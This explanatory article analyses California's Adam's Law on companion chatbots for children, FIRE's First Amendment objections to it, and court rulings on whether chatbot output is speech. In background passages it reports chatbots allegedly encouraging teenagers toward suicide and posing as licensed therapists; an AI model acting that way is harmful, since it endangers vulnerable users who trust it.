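# FIRE's First Amendment objections to Adam's Law, California's companion chatbot law for children

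## What Adam's Law requires, and the free speech tests it faces

Adam's Law, formally Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), is a California statute that restricts how companion chatbots may interact with children, meaning anyone under 18. Companion chatbots are AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026. In November 2026, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech organisation, argued that the law limits minors' access to an expressive medium and so raises a problem under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech. FIRE relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent video games. The strength of FIRE's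 argument depends on what the statute requires companies to do and which legal test a court would apply to each requirement.

### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that Raine had many suicidal conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The law's three authors put the link more strongly, writing in *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release, that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

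The legislature was already considering a chatbot bill at that point, SB 243, which Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker had introduced in January 2025. Newsom signed it on 13 October. The announcement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) also covered AB 1043, a law on age signals that Adam's Law later used. Eichen and Leong (2026) describe SB 243 as fairly light in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide to both chatbot statutes. Operators had to disclose that the chatbot was an AI and keep a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. They owed extra protections only to users they knew were minors. Operators had to tell these minors they were talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

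Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbot would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). That is hard to guarantee for software that writes a new reply each time. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, Newsom called the interactions behind the bill "abhorrent" but wanted a remedy that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". He promised work on a new bill in 2026.

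Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Child safety advocates and civil society groups objected that the legislature was the better place for it, and the two sponsors paused the effort, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Meanwhile, lawmakers moved two parallel bills. AB 2023 went to the inactive file on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). SB 1119, by Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, cleared the legislature the next day. The Senate vote was 39 to 0 and the Assembly vote 64 to 4.

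Business groups opposed earlier drafts of the law. According to another California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to prescriptive and burdensome compliance duties, and the American Innovators Network objected to the cost to startups. OpenAI, whose product had prompted the law, supported it. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the company as saying the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

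### Who must comply, and the choice each operator faces

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, places its duties on the operator, meaning a person or company that makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The statute borrows its broad definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243. As Eichen and Leong point out, the definition depends on what the software can do, so a general-purpose chatbot that remembers past exchanges and can act as a friend when a user wants one probably qualifies. Marketing is not part of the legal definition, although the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support, friendship or romance.

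Adam's Law keeps SB 243's exceptions for customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. It adds exceptions for colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and for employers that offer one only to their own staff.

Every other operator must either determine whether each user is a child or treat every user as a child. To determine age, an operator uses a signal from the phone's operating system or, where that fails, the standard in an earlier California social media law. An operator that does this may then either admit children or keep them out.

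| The operator's choice | Must it determine age? | Who gets the child protections? | What else does it owe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude children | Yes | Nobody, since no children use the service | A published description of how it determines age |
| Admit children | Yes | Child users | Risk assessments, a published child safety policy and audits |
| Treat every user as a child | No | Everyone | Unclear for the risk assessment and audits |

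The last cell is unclear because the statute is awkwardly drafted. Most of it applies only to an operator "who allows child users once age has been determined", and an operator that treats everyone as a child never determines anyone's age. The statute expressly extends the day-to-day protections and the advertising and data rules to all of that operator's users, but it does not expressly do the same for the risk assessment or the audits. A court might well apply those duties anyway, since the operator plainly has children among its users.

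An operator has by far the fewest legal duties if it excludes children, because it then avoids the time limits, the rules on what the chatbot produces, the risk assessment and the audits. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it would in practice ban children from using chatbots, and the law that replaced it still gives a cautious company a reason to exclude them. If an operator instead treats every user as a child, adults must use the children's settings until the operator has actual knowledge that they are not children.

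### What an operator that admits children must do

The most visible duties are the default limits, a group of settings that only a parent can change. The operator must turn off push notifications and lasting memory, which the statute defines as the use of earlier conversations in later ones. It must also cap a single session at one hour and a child's total time with all of its companion chatbots at two hours a day. The daily cap applies to each operator separately, so a child who has used up two hours with one company's chatbot can move to another company's. The time limits apply whatever the subject of the conversation, so an hour of algebra uses up a session.

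Parents can adjust each of these settings from a linked account, and they can shut off access for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are, so a 17-year-old with uninterested parents cannot get a longer session from an operator that obeys the law.

The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store their old conversations so that these users can resume them, as long as it does not use the conversations to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to let an operator turn on lasting memory by default for this age group if it has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to topics the operator has marked as risky.

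Adam's Law also has fourteen output rules, separate from the default limits, that govern what the chatbot produces. An operator must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from, among other things, encouraging self-harm, engaging in obscene material, simulating romantic interest in the child or flattering the child excessively. This standard is less strict than the guarantee in AB 1064, because one bad reply would not by itself prove a violation if the operator's precautions were reasonable. Parents can relax every default limit, but the statute gives them no way to switch off an output rule. The statute makes clear that the chatbot may still give a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances.

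The law also requires the operator to tell a child that they are dealing with an AI, repeat that notice periodically during long conversations, and provide usage reminders. If the chatbot poses a material risk of promoting suicide or self-harm, the operator must have a crisis protocol that refers the child to a hotline or text line.

Under the enacted text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. Press accounts have made this rule sound stricter than it is. Lecher, for example, reported that an operator must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must then also keep the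 relevant records for at least three years.

Before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must carry out a risk assessment. This document has to summarise how the chatbot performed in tests for four kinds of "covered harm":

- foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy;
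- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must explain its testing methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and justify any decision to use only public benchmarks. It must then take and document reasonable steps against the risks it has found. Parents and children can read a child safety policy on the operator's website that describes the protections at a high level, but they cannot see the assessment itself.

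The advertising rules are meant to stop operators from using what children confide in a chatbot to sell things. An operator may not target a child with advertising based on personal information from their chats or on tracking across other businesses' sites and services. It may show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, rough location, device or stated interest in a product during the session. It may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot, and it may use that information only for a short list of purposes, such as running the service or keeping users safe.

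Finally, an outside auditor must check every two years whether the operator has complied, and again before a major update if the risk assessment shows increased danger to children. The operator sends a summary to the state's Attorney General and posts a shorter one online. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only on request and for cause, and it remains confidential. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

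The statute contains two versions of the audit section, both numbered 21814, and which one takes effect depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, became law. It did so on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the second version should apply. That version omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence. AB 1405 requires a state registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only those in the registry may conduct covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

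### When the duties begin

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when operators must start addressing the question of users' age. Most of the other requirements start on 1 July 2027, including the default limits, output rules, notices, risk assessment, and advertising and data rules. Operators already in the market have until 1 January 2029 to complete a first audit.

The staggered start leaves a six-month gap because the repeal of SB 243's rules for known minors has no delayed date. Those rules lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before their replacements take effect. The three-hour break reminder and the specific duty about sexually explicit content will not apply during the gap, though the AI disclosure and suicide protocol for users of every age will remain in force. Nothing in the text suggests that the legislature intended this.

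As of December 2026, no operator is subject to any of the new duties, so a legal challenge brought now would have no record of how they affect anyone's speech.

### The First Amendment tests

The First Amendment forbids the federal and state governments to abridge freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so OpenAI could cut every teenager off after an hour without violating it. It protects people who want to read or listen as well as people who want to speak. Minors have these rights too, although the Supreme Court has given states more power to keep sexual material from minors than from adults.

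The First Amendment does not protect a few kinds of speech. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court listed obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. True threats and child sexual abuse material are also unprotected. A state law letting people sue over books whose authors knowingly make false accusations of theft against them would raise little difficulty, because such accusations are defamation. But a legislature cannot add to the list whenever it finds some speech harmful. In *Stevens*, the government tried to add depictions of animal cruelty, and the Court refused. The output rules on obscene and sexual abuse material sit largely within the traditional exceptions, but flattery, simulated affection and claims to be conscious do not obviously fit any of them.

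For protected speech, how strictly courts review a law depends largely on whether it is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message, while a content-neutral law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to either. The leading modern case is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), about an Arizona town that set different size and time limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to an event. The Court held that the town's sign code was content-based because it classified signs by their message, even though the town's motives were innocent.

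Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Suppose a state banned shops from selling anyone under 18 a novel in which a child runs away from home. Keeping children from running away is surely a compelling interest. But the state would also have to show that the novels contribute to the problem, explain why it didn't restrict films and songs on the same theme, and show that less restrictive measures, such as a helpline or advice to parents, wouldn't work. The ban would almost certainly fail. Governments lose most strict scrutiny cases, though in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) the Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money.

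Content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny. Such a law must serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and courts usually also check that people have other adequate ways to communicate. For example, a city might order every bookshop on a residential street to close at 9 p.m. so that the neighbours can sleep. The order makes books harder to buy, but it applies regardless of their content, and customers can come back in the morning. The city would probably win, and it would not have to prove that a 9 p.m. closing time is the least restrictive option. If it closed the shops at noon, it would probably lose, because closing them in the afternoon would do little to help the neighbours sleep.

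A law can still fail intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court held that a Massachusetts law keeping people 35 feet from abortion clinic entrances was content-neutral, but struck it down because the state had not seriously tried narrower measures.

Which test applies can depend on a detail of drafting. If the city imposed the same closing time only on shops that stock horror novels, the rule would depend on the books' subject and face strict scrutiny. The time limits in Adam's Law raise a similar problem. A session ends after an hour whatever the child and the chatbot have been discussing, which looks content-neutral. But the limit applies only to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. A challenger could argue that this singles out a kind of conversation, while the state could answer that the law is targeting a kind of product.

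## What FIRE argues

FIRE started in 1999 to defend free speech on American university campuses. In 2022 it expanded beyond campuses and changed the last word of its name from Education to Expression. On its website, FIRE describes its record as nonpartisan and its mission as defending the rights "of all Americans to free speech and free thought".

FIRE has gone to court over online speech before, including in two cases that were not about chatbots or children. In *Volokh v. James*, it represented a law professor and two online platforms against a New York law on how social networks handle hateful posts, and a federal judge blocked the law in 2023. The other case involved two Midwesterners who created a Facebook group and an app for reporting the public activity of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Federal officials agreed to end what FIRE's *VICTORY* calls their censorship of both platforms.

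### The November statement and its premises

In November 2026, FIRE invoked *Brown* and argued that Adam's Law restricts minors' access to an expressive, interactive medium. The full text of the statement was not available at the time of writing, so it is unclear who wrote it, where it first appeared, which provisions it names and whether it asks for repeal, amendment or a lawsuit. FIRE's earlier writings don't answer these questions because they are about other bills.

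The outline is still enough to reconstruct the argument. It takes five premises to get from an expressive medium to an unconstitutional law:

1. Conversations with a chatbot are protected expression. FIRE states the core of this when it calls the medium expressive.
2. Minors have a right to receive that expression. The argument needs this premise, since otherwise a limit on minors' access would raise no constitutional problem, but it is not in the outline.
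3. Adam's Law restricts minors' access. FIRE states this, though the outline does not identify the provisions responsible.
4. *Brown* requires strict scrutiny of such a restriction. FIRE cites the case, but the outline does not explain how a ruling on video games carries over to this law.
5. Adam's Law fails strict scrutiny. The argument needs this too, and it is also missing from the outline.

Premise 4 needs more support than a citation. The law in *Brown* was plainly content-based because it barred the sale and rental of certain games to minors for being violent. The time limits in Adam's Law apply whatever the subject. For strict scrutiny to apply to them, FIRE would have to show that they are content-based for some other reason, or that *Brown* also covers content-neutral limits on minors. The output rules are easier to challenge because they name particular things a chatbot may not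 say. FIRE's argument is therefore much stronger if it is mainly about the output rules rather than the default limits, but it is unclear from the outline which of them is its main focus.

Premise 2 matters less if a company sues. An operator could claim that the law restricts its own speech to its customers, much as the video game industry did in *Brown*. FIRE's outline emphasizes minors, but its earlier writings would support either version of the argument.

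### Similar arguments from other organisations

Several writers outside FIRE made a similar argument, and some stated the missing premises. The closest in time was *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (Calvert, 2026), which the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, published on 28 October. Calvert called *Brown* "a formidable bulwark" against lawmakers who want to weaken free speech protections for new communications technologies. According to another AEI commentary, *Brown* established that minors presumptively have a right to lawful speech and that a government must identify an "actual problem" before restricting it.

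TechFreedom, a technology law think tank, goes further. Jung, a lawyer there, argued in *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* that the First Amendment protects minors' access to what chatbots tell them, which is premise 2. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes versions of premises 4 and 5, arguing that bans on AI companions for minors trigger strict scrutiny and fail it. But a ban is easier to attack than Adam's Law, which lets operators that follow its rules admit children.

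FIRE and TechFreedom are easy to confuse because they appear together. Ari Cohn, FIRE's lead counsel for technology policy, and Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom were the guests on *Tech check*, an episode of FIRE's podcast about the lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Barthold's comments there are not FIRE's position.

### Whose rights are at stake

In *Same old playbook, new target*, published while SB 243 was still a bill, FIRE argued that the First Amendment protects the developers who design chatbots and the users who write to them. FIRE does not claim that software has rights. A user chooses words to ask for information or express a thought, much as they would with a search engine, and FIRE argued that this is protected communication "even when software generates the specific response".

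FIRE can therefore defend premise 1 in two ways. Whether a chatbot's replies are anyone's speech is contested, but a child's own messages plainly are speech. A time limit stops the child from writing as well as reading, so a court could reject FIRE's view of the replies and still find that the limit burdens protected expression. This inference goes beyond FIRE's text, in which FIRE treats prompt and reply as parts of one act of communication.

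FIRE offers less support for premise 2. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that restrictions on chatbots come between people and information "they have a constitutionally protected right to access". The passage refers to people in general and does not specify whether a 12-year-old's right is as strong as an adult's.

FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* responded to lawsuits by adults who said that long conversations with ChatGPT had caused them delusions and emotional trauma. FIRE warned that if the suits succeeded, developers would have to remove anything that might trigger their most vulnerable users and treat every adult as if on suicide watch. It opposed extending child-safety laws to adults because adulthood "presumes the capacity for judgment, including the freedom to err".

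An argument that relies on adults' judgment does little to support minors' speech rights, and a defender of Adam's Law could reply that minors' immaturity is a reason to protect them. FIRE could answer that minors have speech rights even if their judgment is weaker, which is roughly the Supreme Court's position. The article never says that restrictions on children are acceptable, so it does not contradict the November statement, but it doesn't provide the argument about minors that the statement depends on.

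The article bears directly on one part of Adam's Law, the option for operators to treat every user as a child. FIRE's complaint about treating adults like minors describes the effect on adults well, although FIRE was writing about court judgments, not this statute.

### Objections to earlier chatbot bills

FIRE first criticized state chatbot bills for three measures it had already opposed for social media: blanket age verification, rigid time limits and mandatory lockouts. *Same old playbook* pointed out that courts had blocked several of the social media laws. Its main example among the chatbot bills was New York's S 5668, which would have required age verification for every user and a 24-hour shutdown of certain companion chatbots when a user expressed thoughts of self-harm. The bill would also have fined providers for "misleading" or "harmful" replies that led to demonstrable harm. FIRE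 called it a "misinformation" bill because it would let the government punish false statements and even true ones that someone found harmful.

The table matches FIRE's earlier objections to the nearest parts of Adam's Law. FIRE did not draw these comparisons itself.

| What FIRE objected to | Where it appeared | Nearest part of Adam's Law | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age verification for every user | New York's S 5668 | Duty to determine age or treat everyone as a child | An operator can avoid checking ages |
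| Rigid time limits | State chatbot bills in general | One hour per session, two hours per day | A parent can change the limits |
| A 24-hour shutdown after signs of self-harm | New York's S 5668 | Crisis duties | The law requires a referral or a notice to a parent |
| A ban on "recreational" chatbots for under-18s | Minnesota's SF 1857 | None | Operators may admit children |
| Undefined "rewarding" features | SB 243 as a bill | Rule against excessive flattery | The rule covers what the chatbot says to a child |
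| Bans on training chatbots to give "emotional support" | Bills expected in 2026 | Rules against flattery and simulated romance | The chatbot may still inform a child about abuse or bullying |

Adam's Law is milder than most of these bills, so FIRE's earlier objections apply to it less strongly. They apply best to its time limits, but a parent can lift those. FIRE could fairly reply that a child's right is still restricted if the child needs a parent's permission to exercise it.

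FIRE objected that SB 243's language about "rewarding" features was vague. It argued that the bill left developers "to guess what speech is off-limits" and so pushed them to censor conversations. The legislature removed that language before passing the bill, so the objection does not apply to the law as enacted. The same reasoning could apply to Adam's Law, because a developer has to decide when praise for a child's essay becomes excessive flattery, and a cautious one may make its chatbot colder than the law requires. But the duty to take "reasonable measures" gives developers some protection when they misjudge a borderline case.

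Age checks have become FIRE's most persistent theme. In *The 'papers, please' era of the internet will decimate your privacy*, published on FIRE's Substack, McLaughlin (2026) argued that verifying someone's age amounts to verifying their identity. She imagined a football fan whom a platform wrongly guesses to be under 16. To keep posting, the fan must give a little-known outside company a picture of their face or an identity document. She added that the same demand would be more invasive for someone writing about abuse, addiction or an embarrassing medical problem. People confide such things to chatbots, so her point readily applies there too. But Adam's Law has operators first use a signal from the phone's operating system, so many adults may not have to provide a picture or document.

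*Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (Coleman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about a Florida package that would in effect require both adults and minors to identify themselves. John Coleman, FIRE's legislative counsel for AI and free expression, wrote the essay under his own name for RealClearPolitics. A version titled *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* opens with the GUARD Act, a Senate bill to keep minors away from AI companions. On 2 December 2026, after its statement on Adam's Law, FIRE published another analysis warning that age checks endanger privacy and free speech online.

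FIRE also opposed compulsory notices before it began writing about companion chatbots. When California passed AB 2839, a law on deceptive digital media about political candidates, Aaron Terr, FIRE's director of public advocacy, objected to the labels it required for satire. FIRE compared them to making a comedian announce each joke in advance. A federal district court later struck down the law, including its disclosure requirements, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. By early 2026 FIRE was objecting to blanket warnings that a user is talking to an AI, arguing that many ordinary conversations don't need one. Adam's Law requires such a notice for children. But a one-line statement of fact is a much smaller burden than a label on political satire, so the *Kohls* ruling helps FIRE less here.

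### What FIRE would do instead

FIRE's preferred alternative is to enforce existing laws. It said the law already covers fraud, forgery, defamation, discrimination and election interference, whatever tool someone uses to commit them. Where there is a real gap, FIRE would accept new legislation that is "narrow, precise, and focused on actionable conduct". Coleman ended his essay by calling for laws that target illegal conduct without burdening the exchange of ideas.

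This view could support premise 5. If existing law dealt adequately with the harms behind Adam's Law, the state would struggle to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means. But FIRE's list leaves out the harm that prompted the law, a chatbot encouraging a child towards suicide. In such a case, there may be no human wrongdoer in the conversation to prosecute, and the obvious remedy under existing law is a lawsuit against the company.

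FIRE is also wary of lawsuits as a remedy. In its article on adults, it rejected the argument that a chatbot is a product whose maker must guard against predictable harm. It pointed out that judges have traditionally not held speakers liable for the effect of their words on a listener's mind, even when the harm was foreseeable, and gave rap lyrics and televised violence as examples. If FIRE takes the same view of lawsuits over children, it cannot easily offer them as the less restrictive alternative to Adam's Law. It would need another alternative, such as parental controls or a narrower statute.

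The risk assessment in Adam's Law covers severe and foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child", so an operator does not have to plan for every possible sensitivity. This answers FIRE's worry about the most vulnerable user, but FIRE might still object to any duty based on the psychological effect of words.

### What FIRE leaves alone

The November outline names no provisions, so it does not show which parts of the law FIRE accepts. The earlier articles give some indication, since *Same old playbook*, *Another year* and the article on adults contain no objection to limits on targeted advertising or on the sale of children's data. The premises about access would not apply to those rules anyway, because a ban on selling a child's chat history doesn't keep the child from chatting.

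FIRE's position on the crisis duties is less clear. *Same old playbook* mentioned a New York law requiring companion chatbots to direct users to crisis services and grouped it with measures that FIRE opposed, but did not explain why a referral to a crisis line would violate anyone's rights. FIRE might object more strongly to the risk assessments and audits, since it has criticised state AI bills that rely on "expansive government oversight" and compelled disclosures. Those bills were much broader than Adam's Law, and FIRE was concerned that they interfered with editorial judgment in the design of AI systems.

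## Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

FIRE starts from the premise that conversations with a chatbot are protected expression. A child who types a message is plainly speaking, but no person wrote the chatbot's reply, so it is less clear whose rights a state violates by restricting it. Lawyers have given three answers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) used all three in a joint court brief.

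| Claim | Who holds the right | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is the developer's speech | The company that built the chatbot | Rulings that protect editors who select other people's words | The developer doesn't know what the chatbot will say |
| The output is the user's speech | The person typing | The user's prompts steer the replies | Asking a question is not the same as writing the answer |
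| The user has a right to receive the output | The person reading | Rulings that protect readers and listeners | Those rulings involved human speakers |

### Why the right to receive is enough for FIRE

FIRE's November argument concerns minors' access, so it relies only on the right to receive information. Suppose a 15-year-old is asking a chatbot about the French Revolution when the session hits its one-hour limit. The teenager loses the rest of the explanation whether or not OpenAI was "speaking". Similarly, if a state barred minors from reading Homer, they could object even though Homer is dead.

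FIRE has nevertheless focused mostly on the rights of developers and users as speakers. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in the Florida case described below, argues that developers express themselves when they select training material and fine-tune a model. FIRE calls the output collaborative because users add their own expression through their prompts. The brief says much less about people who only want to read the output.

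*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), TechFreedom's main paper on the subject, gives a fuller defence of the right to receive. The most useful precedent it cites is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted an issue of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened his rights as the addressee. The Court didn't need to decide whether a publisher in China had any First Amendment rights.

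A state might reply that the right to receive speech covers only what remains after the state has regulated the source. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold a bookseller strictly liable for the contents of every book in his shop. Strict liability would have led him to stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. An AI company facing vague duties could likewise make its chatbot refuse too much.

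These precedents have limits, some of which Barthold acknowledges. The Court has sometimes described the right to receive as the other half of a speaker's right to speak, in which case the right would not exist without a speaker. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), the case on his list that most directly involves minors, only a four-justice plurality supported the students' right to receive ideas. In every case, a human had written the words. Barthold answers that the Court has also valued information for its own sake, and that a text affects its reader in the same way wherever it came from.

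### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal judge in Florida considered these questions in May 2025, in a case about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), recounts his mother's allegations. Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked to chatbots that posed as licensed therapists or as characters from *Game of Thrones*. He spent more time alone in his room and quit his school basketball team. His parents took away his phone on a therapist's advice, but he found it.

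Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. According to the complaint, he had just told a chatbot imitating the character Daenerys Targaryen that he would "come home right now" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google that October. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices.

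Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit. It argued that the claims would violate "the public's right to receive protected speech" (quoted in Courthouse News) and compared them to earlier suits that blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons for suicides. The company was relying on its users' rights rather than its own. Law professor Eric Goldman suggests in his blog post on the ruling, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that it did so because a company that calls itself the speaker would find it harder to deny responsibility when its chatbot defames someone.

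Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, noting that courts regularly recognise the rights of listeners. But she declined to treat the chatbots' output as speech so early in the case, and let most of the claims proceed.

Conway gave two main reasons. First, the defendants compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but in her view they did not explain how the chatbots were similar in the ways that matter. As the law firm Davis+Gilbert reads the order, she was not convinced that humans speak to users through a chatbot as they speak to players through video game characters. Second, she relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about whether an AI's decisions express any human choice.

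The order complicates FIRE's easiest argument, which relies on users' right to receive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an essay on the ruling, points out that the company could assert its users' rights even though the judge had not accepted that there was any speech for them to receive. FIRE can use this argument without identifying a speaker only if a court accepts that text can be speech without one.

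Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He would allow a dispute about who the speaker is, but not about whether the words are speech. This argument is a little too quick, because a parrot also produces words, and nobody would say that a licensing rule for parrots abridges the freedom of speech merely because parrots talk. Garcia's lawyers used a similar example when they cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, an appeals court case about a talking cat, as midwesterncitizen recounts in *When Chatbots Talk*. The *Miles* court said that the cat was not a person with constitutional rights, and Conway wrote the same about the chatbot. FIRE and Goldman objected that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot itself.

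Conway allowed the product liability claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The design problems she cited included the lack of age checks and reporting tools. If a California court drew the same line, the default limits in Adam's Law would look like rules about design, and many of its output rules like rules about expression. Goldman rejects the distinction because he regards an app's design as part of its maker's expression.

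Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE filed its brief in support. The parties settled in January 2026 before any appeals court had decided whether the output was speech. Conway's order is therefore a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and doesn't bind courts in California. The company is now in bankruptcy proceedings, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*, so a different company will probably have to pursue the argument.

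### Curation and Justice Barrett's doubts

Barrett had raised her doubts in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision on Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the facial challenges, but a majority also said that choosing and arranging other people's posts for a feed is expressive under the First Amendment. For example, a platform that removes posts supporting Nazi ideology expresses a view about what belongs there, even though it wrote none of the posts.

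Barthold argues that AI developers make the same kind of choice when they select training data, set a model's objectives and decide what it should refuse to say. His example is Google's image generator, which in 2024 drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google and demanded changes, and Google made them. In his view, this shows that the public already sees AI output as the product of a company's editorial decisions.

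The example shows that a developer can control the general character of the output, but not that the developer means to communicate each reply, which Barthold's argument requires. The *Moody* majority also declined to address "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Thayer thinks that chatbots resemble these feeds because they mostly answer prompts. The comparison works for a chatbot that goes along with whatever the user wants, but it works badly for one whose developer has trained it to refuse to give instructions for making weapons, because that refusal carries out the developer's own policy.

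Barrett, writing only for herself, asked how much of the choice a company could leave to a machine. If people decide to remove posts that take a certain position and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their decision. Barrett questioned whether any person would have made an "inherently expressive choice" if they instead asked a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind most chatbots, to work out what is "hateful" and delete it, but she said only that the answer might be different.

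FIRE replies that people do not hand over control in this way, because a model's judgement of what is hateful comes from human decisions about its training. Barthold prefers *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), in which the Court let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay rights group. He argues that the parade would have been protected even if the organisers had admitted everyone, so an editor need not choose every message to be protected. He compares this to Jackson Pollock's painting, since Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land.

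*Hurley* supports First Amendment protection for speakers who exercise only loose editorial control, but the marchers in that parade had their own messages. A chatbot's new sentences do not come as directly from human contributors. Pollock's paintings are a better comparison, although a court would still have to decide whether a developer who trains a general-purpose system has made something more like a painting or a set of paints.

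### Other rulings on AI and algorithms

As of December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. The closest rulings concern other uses of AI or social media algorithms, and they do not all support the same answer.

Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over ChatGPT's output. FIRE argues that such suits make sense only if the output is speech, since defamation requires a false statement. This is a good argument against treating output as noise. But a court could treat a reply as a harmful statement without deciding that the developer or the chatbot exercised a constitutional right by producing it.

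*Kohls v. Bonta*, the case over California's law on deceptive election media, more clearly protects people who create things with AI. FIRE points out that the court had to regard AI-made videos of candidates as speech to apply the First Amendment to them. But a person chooses to make and publish such a video, so the case offers little guidance on a chatbot's reply that only one child will read.

Rulings on social media have been less helpful to AI companies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, drew on Barrett's concurrence when it ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a challenge to the state's limits on personalised feeds for minors. A North Carolina court also drew on the concurrence in a case against TikTok. Barthold complains that judges are treating a question Barrett left open as if she had answered it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling matters most for Adam's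 Law because federal trial courts in California must follow it, though a feed that ranks people's posts differs from a chatbot that writes its own replies.

In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account, describes the ruling as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. The same reasoning might protect a developer's choice to make a chatbot refuse a topic, but leave it unclear whether the chatbot's ordinary replies are protected.

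The other major dispute is about images. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that make fake nude pictures of people, calling the ban a content-based restriction on speech. A district court refused a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court then temporarily blocked the ban, which does not settle whether the pictures are protected speech.

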